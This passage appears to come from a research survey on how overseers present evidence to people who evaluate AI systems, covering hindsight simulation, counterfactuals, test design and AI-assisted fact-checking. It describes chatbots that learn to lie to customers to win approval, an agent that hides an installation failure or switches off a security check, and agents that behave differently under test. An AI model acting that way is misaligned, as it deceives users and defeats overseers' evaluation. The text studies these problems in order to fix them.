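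An overseer therefore has reason to ask evaluators about the evidence both before and after they see it. An evaluator might request the commands in advance and later say that the bright red highlighting made their judgment harsher than they think is fair. The overseer could then keep the commands, remove the highlighting, and ask for a fresh judgment on a similar case.

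## Simulated outcomes, counterfactuals and tests

An evaluator who has read every command the installation agent ran may still not know whether the user will lose a minute or a week to the hidden failure, whether the agent could have avoided it, or whether the agent would also hide something worse. A record of what happened rarely settles these questions. The overseer can produce evidence that does, but only by making assumptions that a plain record doesn't require.

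| Evidence | What the evaluator learns | What the overseer has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated outcome | What the behaviour would lead to | The simulator covers every consequence the evaluator cares about |
| Counterfactual | What would have happened if the agent had acted differently | The agent could have taken the alternative, and the simulator changes only what would really have changed |
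| Test | How the agent acts in a situation chosen to reveal a difference | The agent would act the same way in ordinary use |

### Judging after the outcome

Developers often collect feedback on a conversation as soon as it ends, before anyone has acted on the advice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this rewards an assistant for raising people's expectations, whether or not it helps them. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, an AI model simulates what the user does next and how it turns out, and the evaluator sees this before judging the conversation.

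Liang and colleagues define two ways to value a conversation. Both average the utility the user would get by acting on the assistant's advice. The foresight value uses the evaluator's beliefs about the world after the conversation, while the hindsight value uses the simulator's estimate.

In their main experiment, a customer shops for a product that meets a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Buying nothing has a utility of 0, and buying something that fails the requirement has a utility of −1. Otherwise, the utility is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. A customer who pays $1,860 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one costs $1,438 therefore gets a utility of 0.77.

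Suppose none of the televisions has 8K resolution. An honest assistant says so, and the customer leaves with a utility of 0. A dishonest assistant claims that the cheapest television has 8K resolution, and the customer buys it. If the evaluator is 90% sure that the claim is true, the foresight value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. With β = 1, the evaluator prefers the dishonest assistant 69% of the time. If a simulation shows the television arriving without 8K resolution, the value drops to −1 and the evaluator prefers the dishonest assistant only 27% of the time.

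The simulator doesn't have to be accurate for this to help. Suppose it assigns probability *q* to the television having 8K resolution, whatever the assistant said. The hindsight value of buying it is then 2*q* − 1. The assistant can raise the evaluator's estimate above 90% by lying more convincingly, but it can't raise *q*, so it gains nothing by making the purchase sound better than it is. This works only if the developer keeps the conversation out of the simulator's prompt, because the simulator might otherwise repeat the assistant's claims.

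Some incentive to mislead can remain, because a lie still affects whether the customer buys. If *q* is mistakenly above one half, buying looks better than leaving, and training rewards whatever persuades the customer to buy, including false claims. The assistant's manner can also influence the verdict, because the evaluator still reads the conversation.

Liang and colleagues also calculate how far ahead evaluators need to see. If they see the first N steps after the conversation, the difference in value between two assistants is off by at most:

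γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9 and rewards that vary by at most 1 point per step, showing 20 steps can leave an error of up to 1.1 points, while showing 50 leaves less than 0.05. The bound covers only what happens after the last step shown, and it assumes the steps shown are correct.

### The shopping experiment

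An AI model, Llama-3.1-70B, supplied all the training judgments in this experiment, played the customer and simulated the outcomes. The chatbots being trained were two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

1. The researchers drew a product category and three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see all the features, but the customer had to ask about them.
2. The simulated customer talked to the chatbot, then bought one of the options or nothing.
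3. In the hindsight condition, the customer then learned how the purchase turned out, for example whether it met the requirement.
4. The customer compared the service at two stores and chose the more satisfactory one.
5. The researchers trained the chatbot on these choices. They used either direct preference optimisation (DPO) or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which relies on a separate reward model.

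Liang and colleagues did the same for restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. For each task, they collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation. The table shows the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled from −1 to 1.

| Training method | What the AI judge saw | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Conversation only | 0.97 | −0.71 |
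| PPO | Conversation and simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | The same, with the chatbot's own model as simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Conversation only | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Conversation and simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Customers of the first chatbot were almost perfectly satisfied, but their average utility was −0.71, so they would have done better on average by buying nothing. Only an unsuitable purchase has a negative utility, so at least 71% of them bought something that failed their requirement. Training with simulated outcomes made the average positive, even when the simulator was the much smaller model. It also raised Llama-3-8B's average score on a set of tests for made-up information, unrelated to shopping, from 0.44 to 0.50, compared with 0.43 after training on immediate judgments.

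Liang and colleagues then tested two finished Llama-3-8B chatbots on 200 people. Each person had a shopping requirement, chose which questions to ask, and read replies that a chatbot had generated in advance. They rated the service, learned whether any item they had bought met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then return the item, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

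| | Chatbot trained on immediate judgments | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

Participants' first ratings of the two chatbots barely differed, so their immediate feedback would not have revealed which one served them better. But the study doesn't show how well people judge simulated outcomes, because participants learned the real outcome and their ratings did not train either chatbot.

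Another study gives some evidence on whether the AI judge was a good substitute for people. In that study, 30 people judged each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the AI judge every time. But with only ten scenarios, a judge that agreed with the majority just 74% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of agreeing on all ten.

A majority vote also hides differences between individuals, and AI models predict individual judgments much less accurately than majority votes. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), AI judges scored about 45% when predicting individual evaluators' preferences on harmlessness and 50% on helpfulness, compared with 33% for random choice. Giving the judges examples of the same person's earlier judgments raised these scores only to 48% and 51%. A model in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) predicted which of two descriptions a particular buyer would choose with 61.6%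 accuracy, which the paper describes as too low to replace human evaluation. An overseer who wants to learn what particular evaluators value therefore still has to ask them.

### A simulator that misses one kind of harm

The shopping simulator only had to predict whether a product met a stated requirement. Many consequences are harder to predict, and a simulator may consistently leave one out.

Suppose an agent can install a program from a verified source, or switch off a security check and finish sooner. The program is worth 5 points to the user, and finishing sooner is worth 1. Switching off the check leads to a break-in one time in ten, and a break-in loses the user 40 points. The safe installation is therefore worth 5 points, and the shortcut is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If the simulator never shows break-ins, the shortcut appears to be worth 6. An evaluator with β = 1 who trusts the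 simulation prefers the shortcut 73% of the time, compared with 5% if they knew the risk.

This simulator meets Liang and colleagues' condition, because nothing the agent says affects the simulator's predictions. But its error depends on what the agent does. It overrates the shortcut by 4 points and rates the safe installation correctly. If it overrated both equally, the error would cancel out when the two are compared, but because it overrates only the shortcut, training rewards the agent for taking it and for any false reassurance that persuades the user to allow it.

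Without the simulation, an evaluator who put the risk of a break-in above 2.5% would have preferred the safe installation. A vivid simulation in which nothing goes wrong could lead them to drop a correct suspicion. It also prevents the overseer from learning how much the evaluator minds break-ins, because someone who would deduct 40 points for a break-in and someone who would deduct none will give the same judgments, however many such simulations they watch.

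The test with a smaller simulator doesn't address this problem, because that simulator was less accurate in general rather than unable to simulate a particular harm. An overseer could ask evaluators what might go wrong before showing them a simulation, then check whether the simulator can produce each of those outcomes. Comparing a sample of simulations with what later happened would reveal some harms nobody thought of.

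Seeing a simulated outcome can distort evaluators' judgments when the outcome depends on luck, even if the simulator is complete. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) repeated an experiment in which people rate a doctor's decision to operate on a patient with a heart condition. Some read that the operation carried an 8% risk of death and succeeded, others that it carried a 2% risk and the patient died. The second decision was safer when the doctor made it, but on a scale from −3 to 3, people rated it 0.88 on average, compared with 1.66 for the first. An evaluator who sees one simulated outcome may similarly blame an agent for bad luck, or approve a reckless decision that happened to succeed.

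Showing several outcomes reduces this problem because the evaluator can then judge the decision by its risks. If the risk of death is 8%, a single simulation will usually show a success, while 20 simulations have an 81% chance of including at least one death.

### What the agent could have done

Suppose the CUDA installation fails. If another version would have worked, the evaluator may blame the agent's choice, but if every version would have failed, the agent had no better option. A counterfactual can show which is true. It also lets the evaluator judge the choice by regret, which compares a decision with the best one available.

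The overseer's choice of which alternative to show can influence the verdict. The same installation looks more careful next to the worst thing the agent could have done than next to the best. The overseer can limit this by fixing a rule in advance, such as always showing the agent's second choice.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) used that rule to help people work out a simulated car's reward function, which rewarded changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. Videos showed the car's actual path alongside the path it would have taken after its second-best action. Some participants saw a bar chart of the expected rewards from the car's actions, either instead of the alternative path or along with it. Participants then said which of two rewards carried more weight for the car.

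| What participants saw | Correct, first study (115 people) | Correct, second study (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Clips of the car's behaviour only | 31% | Not tested |
| Counterfactual paths | 42% | 40% |
| Expected rewards | 45% | 48% |
| Both | 64% | 63% |

Of the explanations Amitai and colleagues tested, only the combination looks clearly useful. They describe each explanation as better than guessing on its own, but their sample question offers two answers, so guessing would be right half the time. The combination improved accuracy without significantly changing people's confidence, but 53% of participants in the second study ranked it last, and 57% ranked the counterfactual videos first. An overseer who let evaluators pick their favourite format would probably have got a worse one.

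Counterfactuals can also raise confidence without improving judgment. *ACTER* (2024) showed 60 people examples of a simulated car crashing. Half saw which earlier action the car should have changed and what it could have done instead, while the others saw only which action to change. Participants then judged new crashes without any explanation. Those who had seen the alternatives identified the action to change 42.6% of the time, against 42.2% for the others, and found a way to prevent the crash 17.0% of the time, against 18.5%. The group shown alternatives was still significantly more confident that it understood the car, and it rated its explanations as more useful. The study didn't test whether a counterfactual helps someone judge the case it describes.

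*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) gave people explanations for the cases they had to judge. Its 70 participants watched an agent fail to make coffee in a simple video game because the researchers had moved, blocked or removed an object. Everyone saw a video and four still images. Some also saw, next to each image, what the world would have had to look like for the agent to do the right thing. This group identified the cause 65% of the time, compared with 27% for the others, and took no longer.

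The task suited this kind of explanation unusually well. The agents had deliberately been trained in a world that never changed, so the generated image probably resembled the scene before the researchers tampered with it, and participants could look for the difference. Participants who saw these images also trusted the agent more, even though they had just watched it fail four times.

The form of a counterfactual matters too. A system that rejects a loan application could report a single income at which it would have approved the loan, or a range of incomes. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared these two forms in an experiment on AI-assisted decisions. Only ranges significantly improved people's understanding compared with no explanation, and they also increased trust.

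These studies measured how well people understood an AI system, not whether their verdicts reflected their values more accurately. They also used simple settings. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far applied counterfactuals for reinforcement learning only in simplified environments such as grids and Atari games. An evaluator reading a coding agent's work faces far more possible alternatives.

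### Finding the case that separates two values

Simulations and counterfactuals add evidence about a case the overseer already has. Sometimes two sets of values lead to the same verdicts on all ordinary work, and the overseer needs a different case to tell them apart.

Suppose an evaluator objects when an agent deletes someone's only copy of a project without asking. They may object to the lack of permission or to the loss of data. Under either hypothesis, freeing disk space adds 2 points and the thing they object to subtracts 6. The evaluator compares each action with doing nothing, which scores 0, and β = 0.5.

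| What the agent does | Return if permission matters | Return if data loss matters | Chance of approval under each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes temporary files, as instructed | 2 | 2 | 73% and 73% |
| Deletes the only copy of a project without asking | −4 | −4 | 12% and 12% |
| Deletes a project that has a backup, without asking | −4 | 2 | 12% and 73% |

The overseer could collect a thousand judgments of the first two actions without learning which hypothesis is right. If the two hypotheses are equally likely, one judgment of the third action yields about 0.30 bits of information about which is right. This matters because an agent trained on the wrong hypothesis might delete any project that has a backup.

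Such cases may be rare in ordinary work, so the overseer has to look for them or build them, much as Amin and Singh's learner moved the walls of a maze. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) automates this search in simulated driving. A designer writes a reward function that makes a self-driving car drive well in the situations seen so far. The method treats this function only as evidence of what the designer wants, and keeps a range of other reward functions that would also explain the designer's choice. It then proposes the road situation with the highest expected information gain, and the designer revises the function to handle it.

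The most informative situations were not the most crowded. In one, the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles. With simulated designers, the method found good reward functions faster than choosing situations at random or choosing those with the closest obstacles. He and Dragan then tested it with 14 robotics experts from their institution. When the method picked the situations, the experts' reward functions led to the fewest violations of seven driving rules, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

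In some of the situations that the experts rated as the clearest edge cases, the car broke none of these rules. In several, it narrowly avoided a collision. An overseer who looked only for rule violations would have missed these situations, though they revealed what the designers had failed to specify. The method needs a simulator and a set of situations that covers whatever the car will meet on the road, because it can't select a kind of situation that the set leaves out.

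Choosing tests by information gain can also lead to a test that makes no practical difference, which is one reason Kleine Buening and colleagues choose environments by expected loss instead. If that loss is zero even in the worst environment, the average of the remaining reward functions leads to the best behaviour in every available environment.

An agent may never do what the overseer wants to ask about. If it always requests permission, for example, no run will show it deleting a backed-up project without asking. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by generating the behaviours itself. It samples several sets of values the person might hold and plans the best behaviour for each. It then searches for the environment and pair of behaviours whose comparison would be most informative.

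Tung and colleagues tested this with 25 people on two robot tasks, carrying a cup across a cluttered table and delivering food through streets. After six comparisons per task, they measured the correlation between the learned rewards and the true ones.

| How the method produced comparisons | Table task (median) | Delivery task (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Designed behaviours and environments | 0.97 | 0.78 |
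| Random behaviours in random environments | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Behaviours based on the current best estimate | 0.51 | 0.38 |

All these differences were statistically significant except that between the first two methods on the table task. People also found the designed comparisons easier to make. These results support evidence design more strongly than a rise in confidence would, because the researchers could check the answers. But like Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, they could check them only because they had told participants what to prefer, such as keeping the cup away from electronics.

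### Examples for judging the agent

Overseers also select examples to show evaluators how an agent behaves. Amitai and colleagues repeated their car study with scenes sampled from the car's typical driving. All the explanations helped when a scene happened to be informative, but when it wasn't, people did worse than chance unless they had both the counterfactual path and the expected rewards. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) selects examples to help a person decide when to stop a driving agent and take over. Its first user studies gave promising but mixed results, partly because participants understood the agent's behaviour differently.

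Informative examples can mislead evaluators about how often an agent fails. Suppose an agent fails in 1% of ordinary tasks but in six of ten edge cases. An evaluator who sees only those ten, and doesn't know how the overseer chose them, may conclude that the agent usually fails. The overseer can use the edge cases to learn what the evaluator values, and a random sample of ordinary tasks to estimate how often the agent fails.

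The agent may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, either because something in the situation reveals that it is a test or because its developer prepared it for tests of that kind. To check, the overseer can look for similar situations in the agent's ordinary logs. If the agent asks before deleting files in every test but often doesn't ask in ordinary use, evaluators should see the ordinary runs as well.

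## Evidence, reasoning and verdicts in fact-checking

An AI assistant that checks a claim for an evaluator finds web pages, selects passages from them, reasons about the passages, and gives a verdict. The overseer can show the evaluator all or part of this work. Fact-checking is a convenient setting for comparing these options because most claims have a right answer, so researchers can measure how often people reach it with each option.

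### Ten ways to present a fact-check

Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports the main experiment on this question. It used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence said that certain nutrients act as fertilisers for algae. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and their majority label served as the right answer.

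The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, copy relevant quotations, reason about each claim and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs, and took the most common verdict. They used the share of runs that agreed with this verdict as the assistant's confidence.

The assistant was right about 87.7% of the sentences. Unaided crowd workers were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the unaided workers' majority vote. Using the workers' verdicts for these sentences and the assistant's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

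Jain and colleagues then asked whether the assistant could help people with the 280 hard sentences, even though it did worse on them than people did. They divided crowd workers into ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked unaided, eight saw different parts of the assistant's output, and the last saw two complete outputs supporting opposite verdicts. All groups could research online, and those with an assistant read warnings that it could be misleading.

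| What raters saw | Accuracy on the 280 sentences | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the assistant | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposing outputs | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

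The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. The paper gives unaided accuracy as 69.3% in a caption, which would make the gain from quotations four points, but as 67.3% in the statistical appendix. Only 67.3% is consistent with the separate figures for when the assistant was right and when it was wrong.

Search results with quotations were the only format that significantly improved overall accuracy (p = 0.023). This evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests, because the researchers compared nine formats with the unaided group. If no format had any effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would have a p-value this low about 19% of the time. The 3.5-point lead of search results with quotations over the format with reasoning and verdicts was not significant. The evidence that reasoning and verdicts did harm when the assistant was wrong is much stronger (p < 0.001).

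### Why verdicts both helped and harmed

A rater can check a quotation against the sentence and decide that it is irrelevant. But showing the rater a verdict, or the reasoning that leads to one, pushes them towards the assistant's answer whether or not it is right.

A simple calculation shows how large this push may have been. Suppose that raters who saw reasoning and verdicts benefited as much from the quotations as everyone else, but copied the assistant's verdict in three out of ten judgments. When the assistant was right, their accuracy would be 0.7 × 79.3 + 30, or about 86%. When it was wrong, their accuracy would be 0.7 × 64.0, or about 45%. Both figures match the table. Raters may not have copied verdicts outright, but deferring to the assistant equally often whether it was right or wrong is enough to explain both the gain and the loss.

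Under the same assumption, copying the assistant's verdict raises the chance of a correct answer by about 21 percentage points when the assistant is right and lowers it by 64 when it is wrong. Copying therefore helps only if the assistant is right more than about 76% of the time. On the hard sentences it was right only 60.5% of the time, so copying did more harm than good.

Across all 1,918 sentences, the assistant was right often enough that evaluators could benefit from copying its verdicts. An overseer who tested formats on the whole set might therefore choose the one with verdicts, then use it on hard cases where it does worse than quotations alone. Jain and colleagues found that some other formats beat quotations when the assistant was more confident. But in those cases the assistant alone did better than people working with it, so there was little reason to ask people.

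Raters who saw the assistant's low confidence alongside its reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than unaided raters when the assistant was wrong. In a separate test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right, but those who saw reasoning and verdicts still made errors by following the assistant.

### Debate, majority votes and practice

The group that saw two opposing outputs did about as well as unaided raters, whether the assistant was right or wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored the material, which was twice as long as in any other format. The assistant also had no training in arguing for an assigned side, and neither output could include a rebuttal of the other. The result is therefore weak evidence about debates in which trained opponents expose each other's omissions.

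To find out how well the whole system could work, the researchers collected more ratings from people who saw search results and quotations. By majority vote, these raters were right about 84.5% of the hard sentences. Combining their verdicts with the assistant's on the other sentences gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the raters were unaided.

This comparison favours the assisted raters, because many of them had more practice. The unaided ratings came from the first wave of the study, while the assisted ratings came from a new wave open to everyone who had taken part before. In a later wave with an unaided group recruited at the same time, individual unaided accuracy on the hard sentences rose from 67.3% to 74.1%. The combined system reached 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with raters who saw quotations. Practice may therefore explain much of the earlier two-point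 gain.

For these practised raters, quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the assistant's complete output, including its confidence, reduced accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. Jain and colleagues conclude that overseers have to keep adapting the help they give as raters improve, but the first benefit from quotations may have been partly luck. It is also unclear how much individual raters improved, because the study compared waves of raters drawn from a pool, and better raters may have been more likely to return.

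The 62% threshold has a similar weakness. The researchers chose it because it gave high accuracy on the sentences they used to report the results, so the combined system might do slightly worse on new ones. The threshold also worked with the third wave's ratings, but those covered the same sentences.

### Measuring over-reliance

Raters over-rely on an assistant when they follow it where it is wrong and so judge worse than they would have without it. They under-rely on it when they fail to benefit from it where it is right. Jain and colleagues measured over-reliance by comparing assisted with unaided raters on the sentences where the assistant's verdict was wrong. They counted every error on the remaining sentences as under-reliance.

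These measures fit poorly when raters never see the assistant's verdict. With quotations, raters made errors on 20.7% of the sentences that the assistant got right, down from 28.7% without help. All of these errors count as under-reliance, even though the raters had no verdict to rely on. The assistant may also have found good quotations and drawn the wrong conclusion from them, in which case relying on its evidence would have been sensible. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that judging each piece of the output separately would give a more accurate measure.

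Group averages can also hide harm. If quotations led ten raters in a hundred to the right answer and eight away from it, accuracy would rise by two percentage points and the measure would show no over-reliance. To find those eight, researchers would have to ask each rater for a verdict before and after showing the quotations.

The lack of a significant loss doesn't rule one out either. When the assistant was wrong, raters with quotations did 2.5 points better than unaided raters. Judging by the standard errors reported for similar comparisons, the uncertainty is roughly eight points either way, so a loss of about five points is still possible.

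The scoring counted "Can't confidently assess" as wrong, although that is sometimes the most reasonable answer. It also treated "unsupported" and "disputed" as "inaccurate", so the scores can't show whether a format helped people distinguish a false claim from one that lacked a source.

### Earlier and later experiments

Researchers had seen explanations cause over-reliance well before this study. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave people help on three tasks from an AI about as accurate as they were. People and AI together did better than either alone, but adding explanations didn't improve their results further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct.

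Jain and colleagues also build on two later studies of how to prevent this. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people relied less on bad advice when they had to reach their own decision before seeing it. In 2023, Chenglei Si and colleagues found that showing people retrieved passages in fact-checking avoided over-reliance, while showing them explanations for both sides reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. The DeepMind results for quotations and opposing outputs are similar, though they come from sentences chosen because the AI was unsure of them.

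A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combinations were more likely to succeed when the people alone were better than the AI. Jain and colleagues gave people only the sentences on which the AI assistant had low confidence, so that people were better than the AI on those sentences even though the AI was better on the task overall.

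AI help can improve people's work without making it better than the AI's. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, describes a study in which raters caught more bugs when they saw critiques written by an AI. But as Jain and colleagues point out, the raters with AI help did not outperform the AI working alone.

Two follow-up studies tried giving people alternatives instead of a single verdict. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people an AI's two most likely answers, each briefly explained, on questions where the AI had low confidence. On 122 test questions, accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points when the AI's preferred answer was right and a non-significant 5.3 points when it was wrong. People tended to settle on the first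 answer and discount the second, even when it was correct.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tried to prevent this by showing up to three answers in random order and hiding the AI's confidence. They collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, with three raters per question in each condition. When the AI was wrong, the accuracy of the raters' majority fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with it. When the AI was right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, so an overseer who looked only at the average would have missed the loss of nearly half the raters' correct answers on questions the AI got wrong.

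On a set of factual questions that required web searches, the same format lowered accuracy by 26.3 points. The AI that supplied the candidate answers had not searched the web and gave conclusions without sources, almost the opposite of the format that worked best for Jain and colleagues. However, Shi and colleagues could not confirm that they had assigned people to conditions at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the result.

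They also describe two errors that would have distorted the comparison further. In early data for one task, the unaided condition had about seven ratings per question and the assisted conditions had three, so unaided majorities looked better simply because more people had voted. On another task, their software discarded a quarter of the unaided answers because people had typed them in an unexpected form. An overseer comparing formats needs to check for both problems.

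### Finding information that people do not already use

These experiments tested directly what helped. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to estimate beforehand which information could improve people's decisions. The method assumes that if people already use a piece of information, it will show up in their decisions.

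Let D be the decisions that people make and V a further piece of information. Imagine an ideal statistician who knows how often every combination of decision, information and truth occurs. R is the highest average score this statistician could achieve with the information in brackets:

Complementary value of V = R(D and V) − R(D)

The value is zero if V is unrelated to the truth or if people's decisions already reflect everything useful in V.

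Suppose half of all claims are true, and fact-checkers are right about 70% of both the true and the false ones. A clue points to the right answer 80% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the fact-checkers' errors. Using the verdicts alone, the statistician is right 70% of the time. Using both the verdicts and the clue, the statistician follows the clue whenever they disagree and is right 80% of the time, so the clue has a complementary value of 10 percentage points.

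If the clue were right only 65% of the time, the statistician would always side with the fact-checkers, and the clue would add nothing to accuracy. It could still help estimate probabilities. When the clue agrees with a fact-checker, the chance that the fact-checker is right rises from 70% to 81%, and when they disagree, it falls to 56%. Guo and colleagues therefore often use scores that reward accurate probabilities, and provide a method for checking whether a ranking of information holds for every such score.

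The same reasoning helps explain the DeepMind results. On the 280 hard sentences, an unaided rater was right and the assistant wrong about 24% of the time, and the reverse happened about 17% of the time, so the rater was right in about 58% of their disagreements. A rater who saw only the assistant's verdict would have done best to ignore it, unless something else, such as the confidence score, showed when to follow it. A quotation can still help, because it gives the rater a reason specific to the sentence.

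In an earlier paper, *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), Guo, Hartline and colleagues applied this approach to an experiment in which people judged whether videos were deepfakes, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. Of seven video features, a flickering face could have improved people's unaided judgments most. The AI already made good use of the flicker, but seeing its prediction only partly made up for people's failure to use it themselves, so pointing out the flicker might have been better.

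### An experiment with house prices

Guo, Wu and colleagues tested the framework with 421 people who estimated the prices of houses in Ames, Iowa. Everyone saw six facts about each house. Four were familiar, such as its size and the year it was built. The researchers disguised the other two, the year of remodelling and a quality rating, by labelling them "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and changing their scales, so people could make little use of them.

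1. Each person estimated the prices of 12 houses without help.
2. The person then saw an AI's estimate for each house and could revise their own. One AI used all six facts, and another used only the four familiar ones. The researchers added noise to the first AI's data so that both had a typical error of about 14%.
3. Some people saw only the estimate. Others also saw how much each fact had raised or lowered it, a standard kind of explanation called SHAP. A third group saw the SHAP explanation with some facts highlighted.

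The highlighting marked the facts through which the AI's estimate could add most to what people already knew. To identify these facts, the researchers first collected unaided estimates from other people.

By Guo and colleagues' measure, the AI with all six facts had about twice the complementary value of the other AI. With highlighting, it reduced people's average error by 6.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for the standard explanation and 6.0 for the estimate alone. Highlighting therefore gave a visible benefit over the estimate alone, but the standard explanation did not, much as Bansal and colleagues had found.

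The measure was less successful at predicting which AI would help more. Averaged over the three formats, the AI with all six facts reduced error by 6.2 points and the other by 6.0, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. With highlighting, the reductions were 6.9 and 5.3 points. If the three groups were about the same size, the AI with less complementary information must have helped slightly more on average in the other two formats, reducing error by about 6.3 points compared with 5.9. People seem to have benefited from the extra information only when the display showed them where it was.

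The researchers built this knowledge gap into the task by disguising two of the facts, and they present the experiment as a proof of concept. In ordinary work, an overseer would have to discover what people overlook. The measure also gives only an upper limit on the improvement, since it assumes that someone uses the information perfectly.

### Judging formats without an answer key

All these comparisons depend on knowing the right answer. There is no right answer when evaluators judge how bad it is for an agent to hide an error, just as there is none in debates about values. Treating the majority's verdict as the right answer would count every evaluator with unusual values as mistaken.

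Using somebody else's preference as the correct answer doesn't solve the problem. In one task, Shi and colleagues asked raters to choose between two AI replies without seeing the earlier conversation, and scored them by whether they matched the original user's choice. On the test questions, the majority choice of unaided raters matched it 46% of the time, close to chance. In one case, the user had preferred a reply that ended by asking about a film, and all three unaided raters chose it too. The AI told assisted raters that the film was irrelevant, and all of them chose the other reply. Shi and colleagues accept that this doesn't prove the assisted raters reasoned badly.

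An assistant can also influence the standard that people apply. In another case, a user worried that writing for streaming audiences had changed the art. One reply engaged with that point, and the other opened with generic reassurance. The assistant broke the choice into smaller questions, including which reply validated the user's concern with more empathy, and filled in answers that favoured the reassuring reply. All three assisted raters chose that reply, while all three unaided raters had chosen the other. Somebody who values empathy most might reasonably agree with the assistant, but it was the assistant that chose to ask about empathy.

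The case against showing verdicts is stronger for values than for facts. A correct verdict on a fact at least makes the rater's answer more accurate, but when an evaluator copies an opinion about values, the overseer learns about the assistant instead of the evaluator. In the installation example, the two evaluators saw the agent's commands and preferred the hidden failure 38% and 3% of the time. If both copied an assistant's recommendation of the hidden failure in three out of ten judgments, those rates would rise to 56% and 32%, and the expected information from one judgment would fall from about 0.16 bits to 0.04. If the assistant recommended the visible failure instead, the information would fall to 0.10 bits.

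This loss follows from Blackwell's theorem, because copying adds noise by replacing a random 30% of the independent answers with the assistant's recommendation. The argument assumes that the evaluators already know the same facts and that their values don't affect how often they copy. If people who care less about concealment copy more often, their copying reveals something about their values.

An overseer can measure this influence without an answer key. The overseer could randomly assign evaluators to one of two displays with the same facts, one recommending that they approve a run and the other that they reject it. Any systematic difference in approval would show the effect of the recommendation. To avoid inventing recommendations, the overseer could use runs on which two real assistants disagree.

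Factual questions behind a value judgment often have right answers, so the overseer can ask evaluators whether the agent hid an error and how much work the user lost, then compare formats by how accurately people answer. That comparison would not show whether a format draws too much attention to one consideration. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) suggests studying how each piece of information changes a person's reasoning, not just whether the person follows the AI's advice. In the study, 25 doctors thought aloud while treating simulated cases of sepsis, a condition for which guidelines often can't settle the best treatment. Some pieces of information prompted doctors to consider alternatives, for example, while others helped them resolve contradictions. Similar interviews could reveal whether a display informs evaluators about hidden errors or mainly influences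 what they care about.

The overseer could also adapt Guo and colleagues' measure by replacing the truth with each evaluator's own verdict after studying the full record at length. The overseer would then calculate which short piece of evidence, added to the evaluator's first impression, would best predict that verdict. This requires evaluators to study at least a sample of cases in full, and it assumes that their later verdict represents their values better than their first.

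## Logs and summaries of AI agents' work

Judging an AI agent's work is a much bigger job than checking a sentence against a quotation. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 real coding sessions, in which the agent typically took about 59 actions. In *Atlas* (2026), a study of how people review research agents, the average run lasted 84 minutes and produced about 170 documents and other artifacts. Evaluators won't read all of this every time, so the overseer has to decide how to shorten it.

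### What a record contains and what summaries drop

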